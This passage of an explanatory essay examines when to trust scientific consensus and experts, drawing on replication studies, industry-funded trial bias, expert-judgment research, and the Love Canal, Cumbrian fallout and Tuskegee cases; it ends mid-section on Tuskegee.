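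The philosopher Peter Vickers offers a test that is easier to apply. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that a claim will last if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community of relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. He sensibly doesn't require unanimity. If 100 scientists each had an independent 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 would accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 would accept it about 97% of the time.

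Vickers has also tried to measure agreement directly. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports that 6,807 scientists in 12 countries answered a survey designed to take ten seconds, a response rate of 33.9%. That is high for a survey of this size, but it leaves room for doubt about whether agreement reaches a 95% threshold. If 98% of respondents to such a survey accepted a claim but only 90% of non-respondents did, overall agreement would be just under 93%.

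### A consensus that held and one that fell

Continental drift is Vickers's main example of a scientific consensus that was later confirmed. Many scientists fiercely opposed the idea in the 20th century, but it later became the consensus. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers points out that a skeptic could at that stage have blamed the agreement on groupthink. Then new instruments allowed scientists to measure the continents moving. He says scientists had also agreed on the ring shape of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA before microscopes could show them.

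Continental drift also does well on Miller's conditions. The evidence for it is of different kinds: matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of an ocean, magnetic stripes in the sea floor and the pattern of earthquakes. It is hard to think of one mistake that would produce them all.

Stomach ulcers are the opposite case. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused them, although a few researchers suspected bacteria. Miller gives several reasons for the agreement. In 1954 a prominent scientist named Palmer published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and others treated it as definitive. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the acid of the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which a single course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself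 with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. In 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work.

Three unrelated pressures led doctors to the same mistake, which shows that a large and varied group can go wrong without anyone organizing it. In hindsight, the consensus did not meet Miller's conditions, because much of the case against a bacterial cause came from one paper and the field neglected the evidence for one. A patient in 1975 would have had trouble finding out either of these things.

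Vickers can save his claim by saying that fewer than 95% of specialists would have called the acid theory an established fact. He may be right, but nobody asked them. His perfect historical record therefore depends on guesses about how past scientists would have answered, and it is tempting to guess "no" once a theory has failed. Oreskes draws a more cautious lesson from history. Vickers quotes her view that scientific truths are "perishable" and replies that nobody seriously expects a future revolution to show that smoking is harmless. His reply is persuasive about smoking, and the 95% test is a good rule of thumb, but the history does not show that the test is infallible.

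### When agreement looks stronger or weaker than it is

Outsiders see only the disagreement that scientists express. In the Soviet Union, biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt risked being sent to a prison camp. Soviet biologists' public support for the theory was almost no evidence that it was true, because they would have given that support even if it was false.

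Scientists can also hide disagreement deliberately. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists had written it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed sharply about how much radiation was safe. According to work by John Beatty that Miller cites, they concealed this because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public handled uncertainty badly. A reader who took each name on the report as a separate endorsement of its conclusions would have been far too confident in them.

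Ridicule is a milder pressure. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) discusses the long period in which scholars mocked reports of stones falling from the sky, but notes that scientists took Ernst Chladni seriously when he studied the stones and that his work helped change minds. Pressure on dissenters does not show that they are right. The few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS struggle to get a hearing, as Miller observes, but the consensus they reject guides successful treatment.

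Manufactured doubt makes solid agreement look shaky. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, describes how the tobacco industry developed the method in the 1950s and other industries copied it. Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran US workplace safety regulation under President Obama, says that companies hire specialist firms to produce studies, publish them in journals and present them to regulators and juries. The companies don't need to win the argument, because they can keep selling the product for as long as it continues.

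One technique is to reanalyze someone else's data. Early studies suggested that nonsmokers married to smokers had about a 25% higher risk of lung cancer. The tobacco industry's strategists did not want to spend years on their own studies, so they planned to obtain the raw data and change the assumptions until the increase disappeared. Michaels says this is easy for an analyst who already knows the result, whereas making a study that found no effect show one is generally difficult. He overstates the contrast, because researchers who try enough analyses can find "effects" in random data too. Other firms review the published literature and give little weight to the studies that found harm, or work through nonprofits with neutral names that conceal who is paying.

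News coverage can make a handful of dissenters look like half the field. If a program interviews one expert on each side and viewers find them equally credible, one expert might triple the odds viewers give a claim, and the other would divide those odds by three. The viewers end up where they started, even if nearly every other expert agrees with one of the two.

### Telling real dissent from manufactured dissent

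An outsider can begin by checking where the dissenters make their case. Anderson lists avoiding peer review as a bad sign, which includes going to the press or to politicians first. No paper in the climate survey she consulted rejected human-caused warming, so the public dispute was largely missing from the journals. This check has become less useful as hired firms have learned to publish in journals, where, Michaels complains, scientists in the same business review their papers.

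Outsiders can also consider financial interests, and Miller's diversity condition applies to dissent as well as to agreement. Dissent from ten critics with no common employer or funder is better evidence than dissent from ten supported by one industry. But the ulcer case shows that financial interests can also favor the consensus, so an outsider should check for them on both sides. Hidden funding makes this harder, and Michaels says much of what is known about it emerged through lawsuits or by accident.

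Dissenters' objections may be the best sign of whether they want the dispute settled. In the campaigns that Michaels describes, critics call animal studies irrelevant, human studies unrepresentative and exposure measurements unreliable, so no possible study could satisfy them. Marshall, by contrast, proposed a rival cause and a treatment that other doctors could try. Dissenters who say what result would settle the matter risk being proved wrong, and someone paid to prolong the dispute would avoid that risk.

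None of these signs proves that a dissenter is wrong. Michaels himself concedes that the conclusions of industry-funded reports are not always false, though he would throw out their literature reviews altogether. That would discard even the reviews that go against the sponsor, which are worth considering for the same reason as the shareholder's "no" about the drug. Sincere dissenters can also look like cranks. Supporters of the bacterial theory of ulcers had low status and worked at the edges of the field, so a layperson who relied on appearances would have dismissed them.

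### How far to defer

Even someone who has found a sound consensus may think it is mistaken. Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated what to do in that case at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Lewis, a former doctor, thinks people should decide which groups of experts are relevant and how much weight each deserves, then adopt the idealized expert consensus that results. He thinks they should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally well informed. For example, someone who has put out the trash when none of the neighbors have probably has the wrong day.

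This position, which its supporters call epistemic modesty, still lets people use their own judgment. Suppose the listener in the first example reads the evidence, finds it unconvincing, and should count this amateur verdict as evidence of 2 to 1 against the claim. If five independent experts have endorsed the claim, the listener's credence should fall only from 96% to 92%. If four of the five were copying, it should fall from 23% to 13%. How far to defer therefore depends heavily on how the experts came to agree.

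Habryka accepts much of this in principle but thinks people will go wrong when they try to follow it, because they have to decide who the experts are, and some will themselves be the leading expert on a question without realizing that they should stop deferring. He also points to "superforecasters", people with good general reasoning skills who have often predicted political events better than specialists. Lewis replies that modesty then means deferring to the superforecasters, since the reason to defer is accuracy, not status, and that most people who disagree with specialists are not superforecasters.

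Habryka also worries that if everyone defers to other people's opinions, an early mistake can spread through the whole group, as in a market panic. Coady also uses these "information cascades", as economists call them, to explain what is true in Goldman's principle. The danger is greatest among researchers, because a consensus is worthless unless somebody examines the evidence. But a researcher can defer to the consensus about what to believe and still test a rival theory that seems improbable, as long as the test requires few resources and the discovery would be important.

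In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives a different reason for departing from authority. He uses the example of a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Learning that the sprinkler is on raises the chance to 90%, and knowing that it is night then adds nothing. Similarly, an expert's authority is evidence that good arguments exist, so someone who already knows all the arguments learns little more from the expert's status.

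The analogy works for a mathematician who has checked every line of a proof. It rarely works for a layperson reading about vaccines, who may have missed or misjudged an argument. Such a person is more like someone who thinks they can hear a sprinkler and should still take the time of night into account. The experts' agreement remains a useful check on whether the layperson has understood the arguments.

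For most people on most scientific questions, Lewis is closer to the truth, provided that the consensus arose from separate lines of work and that dissenters could speak. He acknowledges a weakness in his method, that people can choose their experts to get the answer they want. On whether God exists, he says, philosophers in general lean toward atheism, while philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, lean strongly toward theism. Either group could plausibly count as the experts. Choosing the relevant field before learning what its members think would remove the temptation, but in a famous dispute almost everyone already knows which experts are on which side.

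## How reliable are experts, and what makes some fields more reliable than others?

People need a base rate to judge how much to trust the experts they have chosen to listen to. This is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be correct. Researchers have measured such rates for forecasts, diagnoses, laboratory experiments and drug trials. The rates differ widely, even between two tasks that the same expert performs.

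### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals with good intuitions, expected to disagree but found that they mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experience produces skill only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

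Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both requirements. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders have no comparable signs to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

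Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and they get this feedback all year. They predict rain and temperature better than hail, which they get less practice predicting. Forecasters of distant political events get much less feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts from highly educated specialists and compared them with what happened. After fifteen years, the specialists had done no better than untrained people who read newspapers.

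Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, and call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". They ask how anyone could have predicted the 20th century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But Tetlock's specialists also lacked feedback, since anyone who makes a ten-year forecast must wait ten years to learn whether it was right. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that feedback matters too. Only 4 of 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs exceeded $10 billion in sales, whereas over 40% of a set of technology predictions from 1967 succeeded. The paper gives a lack of accountability as one possible reason for the magazine's poor record. The two sets were judged by different tests of success, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all long-range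 forecasts are equally hopeless.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal among experts. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

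Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they do well. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. The training school's records showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain.

Experts are also inconsistent, and they seldom notice it. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights mechanically to new patients. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They used only what the clinicians already knew, but they produced the same answer for the same profile every time.

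### How often published findings hold up

Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgments that come to mind without calculation. Published findings rest on data and explicit analysis, but a research field needs feedback too, and it gets some when researchers repeat a study with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, coordinated by the psychologist Brian Nosek, reported repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*, an annotated version of the paper, explains that the organizers chose the studies quasi-randomly to limit bias and matched each one with a team that had relevant expertise. Ninety-seven of the original studies had found statistically significant effects, which chance alone would seldom produce. According to *Replication crisis*, only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on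 average about half as large as the originals.

SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, extended the work to other social sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. With each paper counted once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new data gave a significant result with the same pattern. Another 40.4% gave no significant result, and 9.7% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern. The table shows the results by field, with effect sizes expressed as correlations.

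| Field | Papers tested | Share that replicated | Median effect in original | Median effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

These figures don't justify ranking the fields. Education's lead comes from 13 papers, and chance could easily produce differences of this size. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects, mostly in psychology and neighboring fields, and found no robust link between replication rates and field or journal prestige, and no overall improvement over time. Someone who trusts a new finding in economics more than one in psychology needs some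 other reason.

Biomedical experiments have also been hard to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 high-impact papers, with results that Tyner and his colleagues describe as similar to those in the social sciences. Animal experiments replicated less often than the others, perhaps because their effects were smaller. Preclinical research comes before trials in patients, so we can infer little from these results about treatments that doctors already use.

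Effects can shrink on replication even if nobody has cheated. The median original study in SCORE had a sample of 206. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, only about 30% of such studies will find a significant positive effect, and every one of those will overstate it. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish many exaggerated ones. Tyner and his colleagues collected all the results from a subsample of 200 papers and found that about 90% were significant, which suggests that journals do have this preference.

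### A new study, a replicated finding and a textbook

The 49.3% replication rate depends on what counts as success, so it shouldn't be read as the share of new findings that are true. SCORE's researchers tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A strict definition requires the replication's effect to be close in size to the original, while a lenient one requires only that some effect remain when the two studies are pooled.

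A failed replication may also have missed a real effect. The median replication had a sample of 545, which would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalyzed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combined each pair and corrected for bias in the original ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of cases. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's. An effect reported in a new social science paper is therefore probably real, but much smaller than reported.

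Besides replicating a study with new data, researchers can reanalyze its original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes SCORE's attempts to do this. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 74%. In another part of the program, at least five analysts independently examined the data behind each of 100 papers, using any reasonable method they chose. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an unclear one 24% of the time, and reached the opposite conclusion 2% of the time.

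Openness may have improved since then. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The final datasets were fully available for about three-quarters of them. The checkers could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from those datasets, but 28.4% when they had to start from the raw data. Much of the difficulty was in reconstructing how the researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded.

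None of these rates applies to a finding that several teams have already replicated. Suppose a reader gives a reported effect an even chance of being real. If it is real but small, a replication like SCORE's has about a 65% chance of confirming it. If there is no effect, the chance of a significant result in the right direction is about 2.5%. A successful replication is therefore 26 times as likely if the effect is real, and it raises the reader's credence from 50% to 96%. A failed one lowers it from 50% to only 26%. This assumes that the second team would have published either result and shared no flaw with the first.

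A finding can be replicated many times and still be explained wrongly. Tyner and his colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or overlook the same hidden cause. If people who eat breakfast are healthier in every survey, the pattern is real, but breakfast may not be what makes them healthier.

These projects sample recent positive findings, so their results apply even less to textbook knowledge. By the time a claim reaches a textbook, other researchers have usually relied on it for years, and work that depends on a false claim tends to run into problems. Chemists would have noticed by now if the periodic table were wrong. Errors are more likely to survive when little depends on the claim or when everyone makes the same mistake, as doctors did for thirty years about the role of stomach acid in ulcers. Still, a 49% replication rate for new social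 science is no reason to doubt that electrons are smaller than atoms, and the success of physics doesn't make a new paper on diet more reliable.

### Can researchers tell which findings will last?

Tyner and his colleagues warn that "Published and true are not synonyms", and researchers seem to know roughly which papers this applies to. SCORE asked people to predict which findings would replicate. One team used structured group discussions, and the other ran markets in which participants bet on the outcomes. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures are somewhat flattering because each uses the measure of accuracy on which the method scored highest. Three automated systems given the same task did not predict replication consistently.

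Specialists can also predict the results of new studies. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* compared two groups' forecasts for a behavioral experiment. Forecasts by a group of researchers had an average correlation of 0.61 with the effects the experiment found. The other group, 223 people recruited at the University of Auckland, made their first forecasts without help from AI or the internet. Those forecasts had an average correlation of 0.38, and their typical squared error was about three times that of the researchers.

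So social scientists can beat outsiders at predicting the result of an experiment, while Tetlock's specialists could not beat newspaper readers at predicting world events. This difference fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An experiment holds most things constant, and its results arrive soon enough for researchers to learn from them. A sociologist's doubts about a colleague's new survey experiment therefore deserve more weight than the same sociologist's predictions about the country in 2045.

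### What money does to results

Much of the public believes that scientists hold back results their funders dislike, and medical research gives this belief some support. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

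Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, with a margin of error from 17% to 37%, and 34% more likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to interpret, since it was compatible with sponsored studies reporting favorable results anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies.

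More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

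Even if sponsored trials are favorable 27% more often than independent ones, that doesn't show how much a reader should discount them, because companies may be good at choosing which drugs to test. Suppose half of all drugs in independent trials work, and these trials give favorable results for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Then 60% of independent trials are favorable, and a drug with a favorable result has a 75% chance of working. Sponsored trials would be favorable about 76% of the time.

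Either biased trials or better selection of drugs to test could produce that rate. If companies test the same mix of drugs as independent researchers but get favorable results for 62% of the useless ones, a favorable sponsored result means a 59% chance that the drug works. If their trials are as unbiased as independent ones but 77% of the drugs they test work, that chance is 91%. The 27% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether sponsored results deserve more or less trust than independent ones.

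Other evidence points toward bias. Lundh and his colleagues found that sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often than independent studies' did, by a ratio of 0.83, which better drugs can't explain. If the two matched in 90% of independent studies, for example, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a 2008 paper on a vacuum treatment for wounds, also cites a comparison in which company-supported reviews reached more favorable conclusions than Cochrane reviews of the same drugs.

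### How a sound trial can still mislead

Lundh and his colleagues found no sign that sponsored trials were worse than others on the usual checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsored trials did better at blinding, or keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A careful reader using only these checks would have found no reason to trust the sponsored trials less.

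The bias can enter before the trial starts, through the choice of comparator, the treatment the new drug is tested against. A company can test its painkiller against a sugar pill when an effective painkiller already exists, or against too low a dose of a rival. The trial may then be well run but still not show whether the new drug works better than a proper dose of an existing one, which is what patients need to know.

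Analysts have further choices once the data are in. They can count only the patients who completed the treatment as planned, leaving out those who quit, perhaps because the drug made them ill. They can also draw a favorable conclusion from weak results, and the mismatch between results and conclusions suggests some do.

Companies can also leave trials unpublished. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one trial, a company that runs ten trials has a 40% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Each published trial could pass every check, because the fault lies in the missing ones, which also makes the problem hard for outsiders to measure. One manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the randomized trials of the vacuum treatment for wounds, and according to the 2008 paper, the available data were insufficient to show what effect this had.

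A layperson can get around some of these difficulties by looking for an independently funded trial, or at least by reading the results before the conclusion. Rejecting all sponsored trials would go too far, because companies pay for much of the research on new drugs and a 27% difference is far too small to suggest that their results are made up.

### Does disclosing conflicts of interest help?

Journals and governments have responded to the problem mainly by requiring disclosure. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, describes conflicting evidence about how disclosure affects trust. One study associated the nationwide disclosure of industry payments to US physicians with a fall in trust. In another, patients' trust rose when physicians disclosed a bias, apparently because patients took the admission as a sign of honesty or expertise.

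The two studies behind what Hyde calls a "transparency paradox" were about different kinds of disclosure. The first involved a public record of payments, and the second involved physicians who told patients they were biased toward their own specialty, as a surgeon might admit to favoring surgery. People can reasonably think better of someone who volunteers an awkward fact than of someone whose payments turn up in a database. But they are wrong to give the surgeon's recommendation *more* weight after such an admission, which is a reason to get a second opinion.

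A rise or fall in trust can't show whether disclosure has worked. Good disclosure should make people discount claims that serve the discloser's interest, by about the right amount, without changing their other beliefs. Readers can't judge how much to discount a researcher's claims if they learn only that the researcher received company money.

Hyde traces such reactions to excessive expectations. People expect science to deliver proof and to be free of financial interests, even though all research needs funding. As a result, their trust in science doesn't match how trustworthy it is, and political loyalties can shape that trust instead. In Hyde's model, strong liberals trust science too much, strong conservatives trust it too little, and moderates come closest to trusting it the right amount.

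Hyde's best evidence is a study of how a scientific journal's endorsement of the political candidate on the left affected trust in science. Conservatives' trust fell and liberals' rose. A conservative might reasonably have wondered whether the journal's politics affected its choice of papers, but it is harder to see why the endorsement would give a liberal reason to think its chemistry papers were more accurate.

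Hyde admits there is little evidence for the model as a whole. To show that moderates are best calibrated, researchers would have to measure trust and trustworthiness on the same scale, and the existing measures don't match. Surveys measure how much confidence people have in "scientists", while replication projects and drug reviews measure the reliability of particular kinds of claim. Hyde is also too quick to reject conflicts of interest as evidence of bias. Lundh's figures suggest that they are evidence, though weaker than many people assume.

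The proposed remedy is to teach people how science works, including its limits, and not just its results. Someone who knows that about half of new social science findings fail to replicate would be less shocked when one fails, and less likely to conclude that science as a whole is corrupt. Nobody has yet shown that such teaching reduces polarization.

### Matching trust to the claim

The evidence supports very different levels of trust in different kinds of claim, sometimes from the same expert.

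| Kind of claim | Trust the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| A routine judgment with prompt feedback, such as tomorrow's rain | High, but only for that task |
| A political forecast for many years ahead | About as much as an informed newspaper reader deserves |
| One new positive finding in social or behavioral science | About even odds that it will replicate, probably with an effect less than half as large |
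| A specialist panel's forecast of whether a finding will replicate | Right about three times in four |
| A finding that independent teams have replicated | High for the effect, lower for the explanation |
| Textbook knowledge on which much other work depends | Very high |
| A company's trial of its own product | Usually less than for an independent trial, and less for the conclusion than for the results |

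## When has distrust of scientific authority been right?

Base rates describe kinds of claims, but when officials tell someone that a house is safe, that person has to judge one claim from one institution. Some people in that position have had good reason to disbelieve the officials, while others have disbelieved them with terrible consequences. A fair comparison needs both kinds of case, because including only the doubters who were proved right would make distrust look wiser than it is.

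### Love Canal

Love Canal is a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, named after a canal that a developer began and abandoned in the 1890s. From 1942 the Hooker chemical company dumped almost 22,000 tons of waste, including pesticides, in the canal. In 1953 it covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the school board for one dollar, under a contract that freed the company from future liability. The board built an elementary school, and houses went up around it. *When Laypeople are Right and Experts are Wrong* (Fjelland, 2016) reports that most residents did not know about the chemicals.

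After heavy rain in the 1970s, residents began to smell chemicals from the dump. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the state agreed to buy the 239 homes nearest the dump. That fall the health department announced that the rest of the neighborhood was safe. It had assumed that chemicals would spread evenly outward from the dump, so contamination and illness would both fall with distance. It had also compared the outer area as a whole with similar places and found no significant excess of problems such as miscarriages.

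Lois Gibbs, who lived in the outer area and led its homeowners' association, had been collecting reports of illness. One night she stuck a pin in a map for every affected house, and the pins formed narrow paths. Older neighbors remembered stream beds, or swales, that builders had filled in, and photographs from the 1930s showed these beds. Gibbs took the map to the head of the department's research group, who showed little interest, and then to Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher at a nearby institute.

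Paigen had the residents set aside their earlier reports and telephone every home in the area, and more than 75% of homes took part. Her testimony to Congress, *Health Hazards at Love Canal* (Paigen, 1979), compared 314 people in "wet" homes, built on old stream beds or swampy ground, with 826 in "dry" ones.

| Health problem | Wet homes | Dry homes |
|---|---|---|
| Birth defects, residents' data | 20.0% of children | 6.8% |
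| Birth defects, health department's data | 12.5% of children | 5.1% |
| Urinary disease | 7.0% of people | 2.5% |
| Asthma | 4.4% of people | 1.3% |
| Nervous breakdowns | 8.7% of adults | 1.4% |

Among women living in wet areas of Love Canal, 25.2% of pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Fjelland reports this as three times the rate in dry homes, but Paigen compared it with the 8.5% rate in the women's pregnancies before they moved to Love Canal. That comparison is weaker evidence because the women were older during the later pregnancies, and the risk of miscarriage rises with age.

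Paigen told Congress about other weaknesses in the survey. The people who gave and collected the reports were laypeople with a stake in the outcome, and she could not check most of the illnesses against medical records. The survey also covered many of the families whose illnesses had suggested the pattern, so it was not an independent test of that pattern. Officials could have raised these weaknesses, but instead the head of the research group called the work "totally incorrect", and others dismissed it as useless information collected by housewives.

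A simple example shows a flaw in their own analysis. Suppose 160 women become pregnant, 40 of them in wet homes, and 15% of pregnancies normally miscarry. If wet homes double the risk, we would expect 12 miscarriages there instead of 6, and 30 in the whole area instead of 24. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in the wet homes only about 1% of the time, but 30 or more in the whole area about 11% of the time. Someone who pooled all the homes and used the usual 5% threshold would miss a real doubling in roughly 70% of such surveys. A resident who thought there was a 50% chance that the area was safe should therefore have raised that estimate to only about 58% after learning that the analysis found "no significant difference."

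The residents did get out, though not because officials came to accept Paigen's survey. In February 1979 the department advised pregnant women and children under two to leave the outer area as well. In May 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it had found chromosome damage in residents. Two days later, according to the *Love Canal FactPack* (2009) from CHEJ, the campaigning organization Gibbs later founded, angry residents held two of the agency's officials hostage. The White House agreed to a temporary evacuation that week, and in October President Carter signed a bill to fund permanent relocation. Most families had left by the end of 1981. The chromosome study that prompted these events had tested 36 people without a control group, and a better study later found no excess of damage.

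### Whether later studies bear the residents out

The first real support for Gibbs's map came from the department that had dismissed it. *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (Vianna, Polan and colleagues, 1980), a provisional paper by state researchers, tested the stream-bed idea with better methods than Paigen could afford. Neither the Cornell University engineers who mapped the old stream beds nor the interviewers who went door to door knew the hypothesis. Wet areas had 1.9 times as many miscarriages as expected from the rate in dry areas, and 2.2 times as many underweight babies as expected from the rate in upstate New York. The researchers concluded that a slight to moderate excess might have occurred, but they had no direct evidence that chemicals had caused it.

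The governor's panel on hazardous wastes (1980), five physicians, was much harsher about Paigen. It praised her for taking on the task but found her report "literally impossible to interpret" because she had no adequate control group and had ignored age differences between wet and dry homes. It concluded that nobody had shown any acute poisoning and that studies had neither established nor ruled out long-term harm. Paigen replied in Time's *Another look at Love Canal* that her study was only preliminary.

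Gibbs was probably wrong about how the chemicals traveled. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that engineers dug up the main stream bed and found no sign that chemicals had flowed along the bottom. They found scattered, low-level contamination in the fill, which suggests that builders had used tainted soil. Vianna and colleagues had already raised this possibility, noting that miscarriages in the wet areas rose within a year of most of the filling. Fjelland therefore goes too far in stating that the stream-bed hypothesis "was right", though the pattern on the map may still have been real.

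Long-term studies have found less harm than Love Canal residents feared. Gensburg and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents to 1996 and counted 725 deaths, 4% more than statewide rates would predict, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues found slightly fewer cancers than expected overall. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40% above the state rate, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* gives the residents' fears more support, since babies born there before the relocation were significantly more likely to be premature.

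These studies could have missed a good deal because they left out deaths before 1978 and had no measurements of past exposure. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, adds that the former residents were still fairly young in 1996. CHEJ objects that the state's registry of birth defects began only in 1983, after the families had left. The studies are also a poor test of the map, because only about 2.5% of the people in the cancer study had ever lived on a swale or a contaminated hot spot. Paigen had classed more than a quarter of her sample as living in wet homes.

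The residents were right to reject the assurance, because the department had not done the work that would justify it. It is still uncertain whether the outer neighborhood was poisoning them. Distrusting an expert's assurance of safety leaves a person not knowing whether there is danger, but many residents concluded that there was.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials said there was nothing to worry about. Six weeks after the rain, they banned the sale of sheep from the area. Experts predicted the ban would last a few weeks, but parts of it were still in force six years later.

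Fjelland, who takes the case from the sociologist Brian Wynne, attributes the error to a difference in soil. The experts had studied cesium in alkaline clay, which binds it chemically so that plants cannot take it up. Cumbria's hills are acid peat, where cesium stays mobile and enters the grass that sheep eat. Measurements had shown that cesium sinks through both soils similarly, and the experts, trained as physicists, were thinking about radiation coming up from the ground.

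The farmers did not know the chemistry either, but Wynne found when he interviewed them that they knew hill farming. When officials suggested feeding the sheep imported straw, the farmers said their sheep would not touch it. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination, and farmers warned that animals used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition there. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given.

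Many farmers also suspected the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists assured them that the cesium had Chernobyl's signature. By Wynne's account, later analysis attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers could not have established this themselves, but they had watched officials replace one confident forecast with another, which is the kind of track record Goldman thought outsiders could check. That record justified doubting the next forecast about the ban, though not every claim about radiation.

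### Tuskegee and its effect on trust

The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study had no failed predictions by which to judge the researchers. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 600 Black men in rural Alabama, some 400 of whom had syphilis. Doctors told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and described painful spinal taps as a special free treatment. Penicillin had become the standard cure by the late 1940s, but the researchers withheld it to observe how the disease progressed untreated.

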